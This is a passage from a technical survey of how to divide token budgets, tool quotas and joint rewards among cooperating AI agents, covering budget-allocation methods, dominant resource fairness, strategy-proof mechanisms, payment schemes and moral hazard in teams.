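The 90% saving in the first experiment must have come from the limits on rounds and calls and from prompts that stated the agents' remaining budget. The token cap cannot have caused it, because token use in the limited runs had a standard deviation of about 3,200, too small for any of the 70 runs to have come near the cap of 50,000. The drop in success was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), though a test on 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of a few points.

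In the research experiment, one disastrous run without limits accounts for most of the difference in quality. Excluding it reduces the variance ratio from 26.7 to 1.4. The perfect record on delegation shows that the software did the arithmetic correctly when it allocated budgets. The strongest argument for limits is that they stop the rare agent that would otherwise keep running without finishing. In the crisis experiment, one unlimited agent kept evaluating its own drafts and never submitted anything, while its limited counterpart finished.

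### Estimating the value of a token

An operator who wants to equalise the value of the last token across phases of work has to know how quality grows with the number of tokens used. *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) uses a language model, called the controller, to estimate this curve for each phase before the work starts. A short program then uses the curves to divide the token budget among the phases.

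The controller estimates how many tokens a phase needs to reach about half of its potential quality, how many it needs to reach about 90%, and a ceiling *a* for the quality itself. ZEBRA fits the curve

f(x) = a(1 − e^(−bx))

in which a larger *b* means that the phase gets close to its ceiling sooner. If half the quality takes 1,000 tokens, *b* is ln 2 / 1,000, or about 0.00069. If 90% takes 4,000 tokens, *b* is ln 10 / 4,000, or about 0.00058. ZEBRA takes the geometric mean of the two, here 0.00063, after converting tokens to money because the phases use models with different prices.

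Each phase gets x = (1/b) ln(ab/λ), the amount at which the value of its last dollar equals λ, or nothing if that amount is negative. The program tries a value of λ and adds up the amounts. It raises λ if the total exceeds the budget and lowers it if the total falls short, until the total matches the budget. A second version multiplies the phases' qualities instead of adding them, on the view that one bad phase can spoil the whole result.

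Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tested this on 150 programming problems with a pipeline that plans, decomposes, implements and refines, using the now-old models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With a budget of half the pipeline's unlimited spending, the multiplying version kept 94.4% of the unlimited score, while asking the same controller to name a split directly kept 88.1%. Equal shares scored more than 5 points below ZEBRA. The controller's own splits gave refinement about half the budget on every problem, whereas ZEBRA gave it 30–45% on easy problems and 60–66% on harder ones.

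Hamri and Talgam-Cohen also tested a much simpler method, which gave each phase the share of the money it had used in earlier runs without a spending limit. This method tied with the adding version of ZEBRA and did slightly worse than the multiplying version. On a question-answering pipeline whose three phases matter about equally, ZEBRA again beat the controller's direct split but did no better than splitting the money equally.

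The controller also costs money. With the budget set at 50% of unlimited spending, its estimates cost about a third of the budget they divided, and the main results exclude this cost. When the cost came out of the same budget, ZEBRA kept its lead over the direct split at 80% of unlimited spending, but its lead on question answering at 50% was no longer significant. An operator who runs the same pipeline every day could reasonably base the split on past spending and use the estimates only for unfamiliar or expensive jobs.

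### Spending what is left

ZEBRA fixes its allocation before the run. *MeterRouter* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instead makes each decision after measuring the cost of the agents already run. Its router, a small trained network, builds a team for each question one agent at a time. It picks the agent's role, its language model and the earlier messages it will read. It then runs the agent, subtracts the actual cost from the budget and decides whether to add another.

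The router checks the budget twice. Before choosing a model, it rules out any that would cost more than the remaining money, allowing for the cost of a later agent if one still has to run. Before issuing the call, it converts the remaining money into a limit on output. For example, if the final agent has $0.0016 left and reading its input will cost an estimated $0.0004, then $0.0012 remains for output. At $1.20 per million tokens, the agent can write at most 1,000 tokens. This prevents most of the overspending that a check after each call would allow. At least 99.98% of questions stayed within budget. The rare overruns happened because the router estimates input length from bytes, while the token count for the same text varies by model.

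Xu and colleagues trained the router first on successful teams and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and penalized the fraction of the budget spent. They tested it on five benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and programming. With $0.05 available per question, it answered 66.7% of questions correctly and spent $0.0026 per question on average. MasRouter, the most accurate competitor, reached 66.8% for $0.0142, and a debate among several agents reached 66.7% for $0.0101.

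The results are weaker when the budget is small. With a limit of $0.005 per question, MeterRouter scored 61.4% at an average cost of $0.0020. A single agent that used the mid-priced model and reasoned step by step scored 63.0% for $0.0018, although its spending on hard questions was uncapped.

### One agent or several

In the example with 14,000 tokens, a single agent that spent 1,000, 4,000 and 9,000 tokens on the three parts would produce the same value of 443, with no messages to write or read. The example therefore does not show that three agents are better than one. Extra agents help only if they add something else, such as speed, separate context windows or different mistakes.

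Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, work out when different mistakes are worth paying for. In their main model, many agents attempt the same yes-or-no question and vote in small groups, whose verdicts go to further groups until one answer remains. An agent's edge is 0 if it does no better than a coin toss and 1 if it is always right. Giving one agent *x* tokens produces an edge that grows like x^β. Using *N* agents multiplies the edge by about N^s, where

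s = ln(γ(ρ + (1 − ρ)g)) / ln b

Here *b* is the group size, γ is the fraction of the edge that remains after it is put into a message, and ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. A majority vote multiplies a small edge by a factor *g*, which is 1.875 for groups of five independent voters. If *s* is greater than β, splitting the budget beats giving it all to one agent once the budget passes a threshold.

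Suppose β is 0.2, so that doubling one agent's tokens multiplies its edge by 1.15. If γ is 0.9 and ρ is 0.2, *s* is 0.26 and doubling the number of agents multiplies the edge by 1.20, so the budget should go to more agents. If the agents share more of their mistakes and ρ is 0.6, *s* falls to 0.12 and doubling the number of agents multiplies the edge by only 1.09, so the budget should go to one agent. This may well be the case for copies of one model with similar prompts.

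The model also gives the best token allowance for each agent's own work, which is β/(s − β) times the tokens used for communication per agent. With messages of 100 tokens in groups of five, communication takes about 250 tokens per agent, and in the case where the team wins, each agent should get about 780 for its own work. Lossy messages eventually limit the team's advantage. If every answer fits in one agent's context window, reading them all directly is at least as good as passing them through layers. Liu and colleagues tested the theory only in simulations that share its assumptions, so nobody yet knows how well it predicts real teams.

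Most real teams divide the work instead of voting on it. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, compared a single agent with a team of three copies of the same model in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on policy. The three shared a budget of output tokens, set at four times what the single agent needed in a fairly long conversation.

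The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the basic technical checks, and tied with it in the other. Its loss averaged 28 percentage points across the 12 combinations in the main analysis. Conversations in which the team ran out of tokens accounted for about three quarters of that loss. Yang and Shi removed the token limit in three combinations. The team at best matched the single agent, and in one case it used 5.5 times as many tokens to do so.

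The team's design was seriously flawed because the orchestrator never saw the tool descriptions. The database agent followed exactly only 25% of the orchestrator's orders to change a record, against the 90% that Yang and Shi had required in advance. Showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised this to 72% in a small trial, but they did not repeat the main experiment with this change. A further test suggests that dividing the work lowered the success rate. In one telecom combination, a single agent that planned and reviewed its own steps under the team's token limit succeeded in 36% of conversations, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team. But that agent could see the tool descriptions, so the test cannot show how much of the team's lower success rate came from dividing the work and how much from the missing descriptions.

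Yang and Shi tested a rule by Kim and colleagues, who had found on tasks without a user that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. The two combinations clearly below that mark lost 13 and 22 points with teams. Customer service may be a hard case for teams because the customer reveals the problem bit by bit, so nobody can divide it up beforehand. A sensible default is to give the whole budget to one agent. Splitting it becomes more attractive when the parts need few messages between them, the agents tend to make different mistakes, and extra tokens no longer help the single agent.

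### Rules for tools

Tools need their own rules because an operator cannot divide a browser session as finely as a token budget. The closest equivalent to a token budget is a call quota, such as the six web searches that Ye and Tan allowed their researcher agent. Calls come in whole units, so the operator can assign them one at a time, each to the agent whose next call would add the most. This produces the best split if each additional call an agent receives adds less than the one before.

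A larger quota does not always improve results. Yang and Shi let their database agent make up to four lookups in a row before reporting back, and it hit that limit on 17–72% of its lookup orders, depending on the combination. Raising the limit to 25 in two combinations barely changed the results.

Fixed quotas work poorly for rate limits. If a provider accepts 50 requests a minute and the operator permanently assigns ten to each of five agents, every idle agent wastes ten requests a minute, which can't be used later. Guaranteeing each agent a minimum and lending any unused capacity to the others works better.

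A tool that only one agent can use at a time usually has an exclusive lock. An agent requests the tool, waits until it is free, uses it and releases it. A lock would have stopped the two Cursor agents from switching the same browser tab back and forth. If one agent needs the browser for two minutes and another for ten, letting the short job go first makes the total wait two minutes instead of ten. Locks can also halt work. If the page-writer holds the browser and waits for the test database, while the fault-finder holds the database and waits for the browser, neither can continue. Requiring every agent to request tools in the same order prevents this.

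An agent that crashes while holding a lock would block the other agents, so operators often add a time limit that the holder can renew. A limit that is too short interrupts useful work, while one that is too long leaves the tool idle after a crash. A slow agent may also send a command after its time has expired and another agent has taken over. To block these late commands, the tool can number each period of access and refuse commands that carry an old number.

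Access can also depend on the stage of the work. The web shop's agents might edit code freely until testing starts, then only read it, and reach the live payment system only after the tests pass. Yang and Shi's system had two such rules. It blocked any attempt to change a record during a lookup, and once the balance in the shared ledger ran low, it withdrew all tools and let the team only send closing messages to the customer. In that system, 13% of the orchestrator's orders to change a record named a tool that did not exist, which suggests that an agent may need a tool's description even when it isn't allowed to use the tool.

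Limits on tokens, calls and access restrict what an agent uses, but measuring what it achieves requires separate methods. In Ye and Tan's code-review experiment, every run with limits stayed well within its token budget, but 47% of those runs failed to solve the problem.

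## Dividing compute and tools when agents report their own needs

An operator who divides a pool by expected value needs honest estimates, and agents with separate owners or separate rewards may have reasons not to give them. Suppose three agents on the web shop share 60,000 tokens, each needs 30,000, and the rule divides the pool in proportion to their requests. If all three are honest, each gets 20,000. If the page-writer requests 60,000 instead, it gets 30,000 and the others get 15,000 each. If the others also double their requests, each agent gets 20,000 again, and the operator can no longer learn anything from the requests.

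Measuring agents' past use instead of asking what they need does not necessarily help. Operators of shared computing clusters say that one search company gave dedicated machines only to jobs that would keep them busy, so users added infinite loops to their programs. It is better to look for a strategy-proof rule, under which no agent gains by misreporting its needs, whatever the others report.

### One resource

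Max-min fairness is such a rule for a single resource. It makes the smallest allocation as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on, without giving any agent more than it requests. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2022) describes it as the default in most operating systems.

To compute the allocation, the operator raises every agent's amount at the same rate, stops raising an agent's amount when it reaches the agent's request, and continues with the rest until the pool is empty. Suppose the pool holds 80,000 tokens and the requests are 20,000, 50,000 and 80,000. The agent with the smallest request gets all 20,000, and the other two get 30,000 each.

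If the agent that needs 20,000 requested 40,000, it would receive about 26,700, but it would have no use for the extra tokens. The other two each get the common level of 30,000. Requesting more would not raise their shares, and requesting less than 30,000 would leave them with fewer tokens than they could use. The argument depends on surplus tokens having no value. If an agent could save them for another job or sell them, it would have a reason to exaggerate.

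### Dominant resource fairness

Agents usually need several resources at once. Suppose two agents share 9 accelerator-hours (hours on a chip built for AI computing) and 18 search calls. Each of agent A's tasks needs 1 hour and 4 calls, and each of agent B's tasks needs 3 hours and 1 call. An equal split gives each agent 4.5 hours and 9 calls. A then completes 2.25 tasks and has hours left over, while B completes 1.5 tasks and has calls left over.

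Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011), in *Dominant Resource Fairness*, proposed a rule that avoids much of this waste. It works as follows.

1. For each agent, divide the amount of each resource that a task needs by the total supply.
2. Find the resource with the largest fraction. This is the agent's dominant resource.
3. Raise all agents' allocations together, so that they always hold equal shares of their dominant resources, until some resource runs out.
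4. Freeze every agent that needs the exhausted resource, and continue with any others.

One of A's tasks uses 1/9 of the hours and 4/18 = 2/9 of the calls, so calls are A's dominant resource. One of B's tasks uses 1/3 of the hours and 1/18 of the calls, so hours are B's dominant resource. If A completes *y* tasks and B completes *z*, equal dominant shares require 2y/9 = z/3, or z = 2y/3. The two agents then use y + 3z = 3y hours, and the hours run out at y = 3 and z = 2. A gets 3 hours and 12 calls, B gets 6 hours and 2 calls, and each has two thirds of its dominant resource. Both complete more tasks than under the equal split.

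Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, give a formula for the common share when every agent needs every resource:

x = 1 / max_r Σ_i d_ir

Here d_ir is the fraction of resource *r* that one of agent *i*'s tasks uses, divided by the fraction of the agent's dominant resource that the task uses. A's values are 1/2 for hours and 1 for calls, and B's are 1 for hours and 1/6 for calls. The sums are 3/2 for hours and 7/6 for calls, so x = 2/3.

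The formula makes it easy to see what A could achieve by lying.

| A's claim per task | Common share | A's hours | A's calls | Tasks A really completes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4), the truth | 0.67 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| (1, 6) | 0.75 | 2.25 | 13.5 | 2.25 |
| (1, 3) | 0.60 | 3.6 | 10.8 | 2.7 |
| (2, 4) | 0.50 | 4.5 | 9 | 2.25 |

Each lie gets A more of one resource and less of the other, and A needs both.

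### Why lying does not pay

Dominant resource fairness has four attractive properties. One is that each agent does at least as well as it would with an equal split. An equal split among *n* agents gives each agent 1/*n* of its dominant resource. Under dominant resource fairness, the common share is at least 1/*n*, because the d_ir for any one resource add up to at most *n*.

No agent envies another. Each has *x* of its dominant resource and nobody has more than *x* of any resource, so no agent could complete more tasks with another's allocation. The rule also leaves nothing unallocated that an agent could use. In the example, 4 search calls remain, but neither agent can use them because no hours are left.

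The fourth property is strategy-proofness. *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance through Proportional Fairness* (Bonald and Roberts, 2014) gives a short proof. If a lie doesn't raise the common share, the liar gets no more of its true dominant resource than it would by reporting honestly, so it completes no more tasks. If the lie does raise the common share, every other agent gets more of the resource that ran out under honest reports. That leaves less of it for the liar, whose tasks all need it. For example, when A claims (1, 6), B's hours rise from 6 to 6.75.

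Parkes and colleagues extend the proof to agents with different weights and to agents that do not need every resource. They also show that a group of agents cannot all gain by lying together.

### When one resource can replace another

These results assume that every agent uses resources in fixed proportions, which economists call Leontief preferences. That is plausible for a program that always needs 2 processors and 1 gigabyte of memory. But an AI agent can often substitute one resource for another, for example by looking up an answer with the search tool instead of using more model calls to work it out.

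Suppose A can complete a task either by searching, which takes one hour and four calls, or by reasoning for longer, which takes two hours and one call. The rule lets it report only one ratio. If each of B's tasks needs three hours and one call, A's best report is one hour for every two calls. A then gets 4.5 hours and 9 calls, does about 40% of its tasks by reasoning, and completes 3.2 tasks instead of 3. If each of B's tasks needs one hour and four calls, A's best report is one hour for every call, which lets it complete 3.4 tasks, compared with 3.2 if it still reported one hour for every two calls.

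A's best report therefore depends on what B reports, and A gains by finding out. The rule is no longer strategy-proof for such an agent, although the gain here is small. An operator can test whether an agent needs resources in fixed proportions by giving it resources in the ratio it reported and then halving only the search calls. Fixed proportions describe the agent well if it then completes half as many tasks, but not if it completes nearly as many as before by thinking for longer.

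Another objection is that dominant resource fairness can give an agent less because it uses a resource that nobody is short of. *No justified complaints* (2011) has an example that also works with accelerator-hours and search calls. Dominant resource fairness gives two agents 40% of the first resource each and a third agent only 20%, because the third also uses 40% of the second resource, even though 44% of the second resource remains unused. Giving each agent a third of the first resource would still leave 20% of the second idle, so the third agent could reasonably object that its use of a plentiful resource should not count against it.

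### The price of honest reports

Researchers usually measure the efficiency of these rules by adding up the fraction of its dominant resource that each agent can use. Suppose 100 agents share hours and search calls. One needs only hours, one needs only calls, and 98 need both in proportion to the supply. The total is highest, at 2, if the first two agents take everything. A rule that guarantees every agent at least the value of an equal split must give the other 98 agents 98% of both resources, which lowers the total to 1.02.

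Parkes and colleagues proved that with *m* resources, dominant resource fairness can lose a factor of about *m* in this way, as can any rule that guarantees the value of an equal split, freedom from envy, or strategy-proofness. However, the two specialists could hardly expect to take everything, so we can learn little from this comparison about how much is lost by ensuring honest reports in particular.

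*The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Lou and Luo, September 2026) isolates the loss due to strategyproofness by comparing each rule with the best allocation that is envy-free and at least as good for every agent as an equal split. Agents can manipulate a rule that picks this fair optimum. Suppose one agent needs the two resources in the ratio 1 to 1/2 and another needs them in the ratio 3/5 to 1, measured as fractions of supply. The fair optimum gives them 4/7 and 5/7 of their dominant resources. If the first agent claims the ratio 1 to 3/5, each gets 5/8, which is more than the 4/7 the first agent gets by reporting truthfully.

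Lou and Luo's own rule, Corrected Resource Balancing, gives both agents 5/8 whether or not the first one lies. It first guarantees each agent the value of an equal split. It then balances the load on the two resources but leaves one agent's contribution out of each side of the comparison, which removes the incentive to shift the balance by lying. In this example the total falls from 1.29 to 1.25.

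With two resources and *n* agents, the fair optimum is at most 1 + 1/*n* times as good as this rule's result. For 20 agents, getting honest reports therefore means giving up at most about 5%. Dominant resource fairness can fall short of the fair optimum by a factor of 2, according to *Fair and Efficient Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (2022).

The result does not carry over to three or more resources, where Lou and Luo prove that any strategy-proof rule with the equal-split guarantee can lose a factor of *m*, even if it uses random draws. An operator who divides model calls, search calls and browser time therefore cannot get a better worst-case guarantee from such a rule than from dominant resource fairness. The theorem does not show how often such cases arise, and the measure does not account for how much each agent's work is worth to the operator.

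### Demands that change from day to day

An agent's needs usually change during a project. If the operator applies max-min fairness separately each day, an agent gets no credit for days when it asked for nothing. Fikioris and colleagues study a rule that evens out the agents' total allocations to date, as far as each day's requests allow. This rule is fairer over time, but an agent can manipulate it by requesting less than it needs.

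In the following example, 16 accelerator-hours are available each day, and every agent that wants hours could use all of them.

| Day | Agents that want hours | All agents honest | A requests nothing on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A 8, B 8 | B 16 |
| 2 | B and C | B 4, C 12 | C 16 |
| 3 | A and B | A 10, B 6 | A 16 |
| 4 | A and C | A 5, C 11 | A 8, C 8 |
| A's total | | 23 | 24 |

A gives up its hours on day 1, which raises B's running total, so on day 2 C gets all the hours and B gets none. C then has a high running total when it competes with A on day 4. The lie helps A only because A correctly predicts who will want hours on each day. If C had wanted none on day 4, A would have had 32 hours instead of 34.

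Fikioris and colleagues proved that with one resource, no lie can increase an agent's total by more than half, and they constructed cases where the gain reaches about 41%. Requesting too much never helps. With several resources that every agent needs, a lie can increase an agent's total by up to a factor of 1 + ρ, where ρ depends on how important each resource is to that agent compared with the other agents. Since ρ can be large, this guarantee is weaker than the one for a single resource. Finding a lie that helps still requires knowing future demands, and a wrong guess can leave the agent worse off.

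Bonald and Roberts go further and argue that strategy-proofness matters little when jobs come and go. They prefer proportional fairness, which maximises the product of the numbers of tasks that the jobs run. Under this rule, a job that overstates its needs can gain or lose, depending on what the other jobs need. Suppose there is one unit of each of two resources. Each task of the first job needs half a unit of the first resource and a whole unit of the second, and each task of the second job needs the reverse. Each job then runs 2/3 of a task. If the first job claims to need 2/3 of a unit of the first resource instead of 1/2, it runs 3/4 of a task. But if the second job needs only 1/3 of a unit of the second resource, the same lie reduces what the first job runs from 4/5 of a task to 3/4.

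Lying about a job's needs without knowing those of its neighbours can therefore easily hurt the job. In Bonald and Roberts's simulations of randomly arriving jobs, proportional fairness also offered a better trade-off between speed and fairness. Their argument about lying seems sound for a public cluster with thousands of strangers, but it is weaker for a small team of AI agents that work together for weeks and can read one another's logs.

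### Tools that come in whole units

All of these calculations allow fractions of a task, but half a browser session is usually worth nothing. If two agents want the only session, giving it to one makes the other envious, and giving it to neither wastes it. Parkes and colleagues therefore relax the condition so that one agent may envy another, provided that the envy would disappear if the other gave up the resources for one task.

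No strategy-proof rule can both avoid waste and meet even this weaker condition. Nor can one both avoid waste and guarantee everyone the value of an equal split. Parkes and colleagues give up strategy-proofness and propose a rule called SequentialMinMax, which has the other properties. It assigns one task at a time, choosing the agent so that the largest share held by anyone stays as small as possible.

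Another version of dominant resource fairness allocates whole tasks, giving the next one to the agent with the smallest dominant share. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (Metin, 2025) applies this version to the example with 9 hours and 18 calls. The tasks go to B, A, A, B and A, in that order, so A again ends with 3 tasks and B with 2.

Metin also claims that inflated demands can win an agent more under this version. This happens, for example, when two agents share three browser sessions, each task needs one session, and both have plenty of tasks. If both are honest, each gets one session and a tie-break decides who gets the third. If only A claims that each of its tasks needs two sessions, it gets two whether it goes first or second. If both lie this way, one gets two sessions, the other gets none, and the last session stays idle.

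Metin's remedy is to compute the fractional shares and round them down to whole tasks. Each honest agent is entitled to 1.5 sessions and gets one, and the third session stays idle until the operator decides what to do with leftovers. An agent that claims to need two sessions per task is also entitled to 1.5, but by its own claim that is not enough for one task, so it gets none.

### Paying for a slot

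The rules so far compare how much of each resource the agents can use, but not how valuable their work is. An operator with one indivisible compute slot may want to give it to the agent that values it most, and payments can remove the agents' incentive to exaggerate how much they value it.

Suppose the slot is worth $9 to the server-writer's owner, $6 to the page-writer's and $2 to the fault-finder's. If the slot goes to the highest bidder at the price it bid, the server-writer's owner gains by bidding less than $9. A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment removes this incentive by charging each agent for the loss that its presence causes the others:

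payment of agent *i* = (best total value for the others if *i* were absent) − (total value for the others in the chosen allocation)

Without the server-writer, the page-writer would have got the slot and the others' total would have been $6 instead of $0. The server-writer's owner therefore pays $6 and still gains $3, and the losers pay nothing.

A winner's own bid does not affect this price. Whatever the others bid, an agent does at least as well by bidding its true value as by bidding anything else. If the server-writer bids $7, it still wins and pays $6. If it bids $5, it loses a slot that would have gained it $3. If the page-writer bids $10, it wins but pays $9 for a slot worth $6 to it.

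The argument assumes that an agent's gain is the value of what it receives minus what it pays. Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* that the guarantee does not protect against groups of agents that coordinate their bids. For instance, if the page-writer and the server-writer have the same owner, the page-writer can bid nothing and the price falls to $2. The bidders also have to trust the operator, who could invent a rival bid of $8.90.

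### Artificial credits

When one company owns all the agents, charging them dollars only moves money from one of its accounts to another. The company can instead give each agent a fixed number of credits that buy only compute. The credits have value when compute is divided over repeated rounds, because an agent that spends them in one round has fewer for later rounds.

Suppose there is one slot tonight and one tomorrow night, and each agent starts with 10 credits. Agent A values tonight's slot at 9 and tomorrow's at 1, while agent B values each at 5. The highest bidder wins and pays the other agent's bid. Tonight A bids 8 and B bids 3, so A wins, pays 3 and has 7 credits left. Tomorrow B still has 10 credits and can outbid A. The total value is then 9 + 5 = 14, the highest possible, and the operator did not need to know in advance which night mattered more to A.

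But credits do not give the same guarantee as money. Unspent credits are useless after the last night, so each agent may as well bid everything it has left that night. If A has 7 credits and B has 4, A wins even though the slot is worth 1 to A and 5 to B. Letting agents carry credits over to later projects postpones this problem, but only for agents that care about those projects.

Agents can also manipulate a credit market by misreporting what their tasks require. Under competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, every agent gets the same budget and prices adjust until demand matches supply. Slides from UC Berkeley apply this to the same quantities as the example with 9 hours and 18 calls. If both agents are honest, B gets 55% of the hours, enough for about 1.6 tasks. If B claims to need 2 calls per task instead of 1, it gets 60%, enough for 1.8. The false claim makes calls more expensive,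 so A has less to spend on hours and their price falls. Under dominant resource fairness, B would get enough for 2 tasks with or without the lie.

Credits are also worth only as much to an agent as the things they can buy. Suppose training rewards the fault-finder for the length of its reports and not for the faults it finds. It has no use for more test runs, so extra credits will not persuade it to test more carefully. It also loses nothing by spending the credits it already has on pointless runs, so charging credits for runs does not deter waste.

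An operator can make credits more valuable by subtracting spent credits from the agent's training reward or by letting the agent's owner exchange unspent credits for money. The rate at which credits convert to reward or money then determines how strongly the agent tries to save them, and an agent that saves every credit may do too little work. Rewarding effort that the operator cannot observe requires a different kind of rule.

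### Prices for chains of services

Markets become harder to run when agents buy services that depend on other services. Suppose agent A needs both a browser session and a search connection, and the pair is worth 3 to it. Agent B needs only one of them, and either is worth 2 to it. The best allocation gives both to A. But B will want one unless each price is at least 2, and A won't pay 4 for a pair worth 3, so no prices can produce that allocation.

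The usual way to rule this out is to require *gross substitutes*. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) defines this as the condition that raising one item's price never reduces demand for another. A's demand violates this condition because a higher price for browser sessions can stop A from buying search connections. One remedy is to sell a session and a connection as a package, so that A chooses among whole packages.

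Different packages may still compete for the same components. Lovén and colleagues model this with a graph of services, in which each component's capacity limits the combined use of all the services that depend on it. They find that the market works well if the components' sets of dependent services form a laminar family, meaning that any two sets are either nested or completely separate.

The possible allocations then form a *polymatroid*: each group of services has a limit on its total use, and the larger the group, the less an added service raises that limit. If each task needs one packaged service, the operator can find the best allocation by accepting tasks in order of value and skipping any that no longer fit. Prices that balance supply and demand also exist if an agent's tasks do not share a budget or depend on one another.

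Accepting tasks in order of value can miss the best total when the tasks need overlapping sets of tools. The web shop has one free slot on a browser and one on an image model. A screenshot needs the browser and is worth 4, a caption needs the image model and is worth 4, and a visual check needs both and is worth 5. The shop accepts the visual check first, which blocks the other two, so the total is 5 instead of 8.

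This mistake also gives agents a reason to lie. If the screenshot's owner claims a value of 6, the operator accepts the screenshot and then the caption. The owner's payment, computed with the same method, is 5 − 4 = 1, so the owner gains 3 by lying. If the operator had compared all the combinations, the owner would have gained the same amount by reporting honestly. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments therefore encourage honesty only if the operator finds the best allocation.

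Lovén and colleagues tested this in simulations with eight components. In a network with a laminar structure, accepting tasks in order of value always found the best allocation. When one added dependency made two sets overlap, this method missed the best allocation in 14.7% of rounds under high load. The worst of 2,000 rounds still reached 95% of the best value.

Agents could profit from lying in the same circumstances. The researchers searched for profitable misreports at 20 combinations of team size and capacity. In the laminar networks, agents could gain nothing by misreporting under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments. With the overlap and tasks accepted in order of value, lying was profitable at 13 of the 20 combinations.

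A joint token budget can create an overlap by itself. When Lovén and colleagues gave two services in separate parts of the laminar network a joint token budget, the simple method fell short in 14.4% of rounds. Splitting the budget between the two parts solved the problem, but the network then admitted about 10 fewer units of work per round.

Even when suitable prices exist, agents can still gain by lying to the market that sets them. Lovén and colleagues tested a market that adjusted its prices 15 times and then rationed what was left according to the values that agents had reported. Even in one of the laminar networks, agents could gain by lying at 12 of the 20 combinations, usually by overstating their values by 10–30%. At a tenth of normal capacity, they could gain by lying in 94% of runs.

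Fixed prices avoid this because they do not depend on reported values. An operator can announce a price for each service and admit willing buyers in order of arrival. Under high load, fixed prices performed about as well as the adjusting market did with honest bidders, and they performed slightly worse under medium load. Fixed prices seem the better choice for a large system whose agents may lie, although someone has to choose good prices in advance. For a team of three agents, the operator can compare every combination of tasks and charge Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, provided the agents' owners care about the money.

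## Sharing a joint reward when effort is hidden

Prices and quotas work for things that can be measured. But when the company pays for a finished web shop, it sees only whether the shop passes its tests, and the agents have to divide the fee without a record of who worked for it. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that, under fairly mild assumptions, no way of dividing an entire joint reward gets every agent to work as hard as would be best for the team.

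### Two agents who split what they produce

Suppose two agents choose efforts e₁ and e₂, which can be any amounts from zero upwards. Their output is e₁ + e₂, and each bears a cost of e²/2, so each additional bit of effort costs more than the last. The surplus is the output minus both costs:

e₁ + e₂ − e₁²/2 − e₂²/2

Each extra unit of effort adds 1 to output, and its marginal cost at effort *e* is *e*, so the surplus is highest when both agents choose an effort of 1. Output is then 2, each agent's cost is 0.5, and the surplus is 1.

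If the agents split the output equally, each gets only half of what its extra effort produces but bears the whole cost of that effort. So each agent chooses an effort of 1/2. Output falls to 1, each agent's cost to 0.125, and the surplus to 0.75. Other fixed splits give a smaller surplus.

| Division of the output | Efforts | Output | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible efforts | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
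| Half each | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Everything to one agent | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The loss grows with team size. If ten such agents split the output equally, each chooses an effort of 0.1, and the surplus is 0.95 instead of a possible 5. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) also finds that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the principal observes only the joint output.

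### The theorem and its proof

Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes that fills gaps in Holmström's own proof, states the assumptions as follows.

- There are at least two agents, and each chooses its effort from a continuous range.
- Output depends only on the efforts. It rises smoothly with each agent's effort, and returns to effort never increase.
- An agent's gain is its payment minus its cost of effort. The cost rises smoothly, and each additional bit of effort costs at least as much as the last.
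- At the efficient efforts, every agent does some work and the surplus is positive.
- Payments depend only on total output and always add up to it exactly. They can be negative, which means the rule may fine an agent.

Under these assumptions, the efficient efforts are never a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

If payments change smoothly with output, no rule that divides the whole output among two or more agents can lead self-interested agents to choose the efficient efforts. Let Y be the output, e_i agent *i*'s effort, c_i the cost of that effort and s_i(Y) the agent's payment. At the efficient efforts, a little more effort adds as much to output as it adds to cost, so ∂Y/∂e_i = c_i′. A self-interested agent stops where s_i′ · ∂Y/∂e_i = c_i′. Both equations hold only if s_i′ = 1, which means that each agent receives the whole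 of any extra output. But the payments add up to the output, so their slopes add up to 1 and cannot each equal 1 when there are two or more agents.

Border titles this a "Fake Proof" because a rule may have jumps. For instance, it could cut everyone's reward sharply as soon as output falls a little short. The full proof covers such rules too.

1. Take a small amount ε. Each agent could reduce output by ε by working a little less. The rule sees only the output, so it makes the same payments whichever agent slacked.
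2. To deter an agent, the rule must cut its pay by at least the cost it would save. Near the efficient efforts this saving is about ε, because the last bit of effort costs what it produces.
3. The rule doesn't know whom to deter, so it must cut every agent's pay by about ε. The cuts add up to about nε.
4. Output has fallen by only ε, and the payments have to add up to the output. With two or more agents, this is impossible.

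In the example, an agent that reduces its effort from 1 to 0.9 saves 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095. Deterring both agents therefore requires cutting their combined reward by at least 0.19, but output falls by only 0.1. Fines do not help, because budget balance requires any fine on one agent to go to the other, who then gains when output falls.

### Letting someone else keep the money

The problem disappears if the payments can add up to less than the output. Suppose each agent receives half of the output if the output is at least 2, and nothing otherwise. Efforts of 1 and 1 are then an equilibrium. Each agent gets 1 and bears a cost of 0.5, which leaves 0.5. An agent that works less gets nothing, so it can't do better than zero. An agent that works more gets only half of the extra output, which is less than the extra effort costs.

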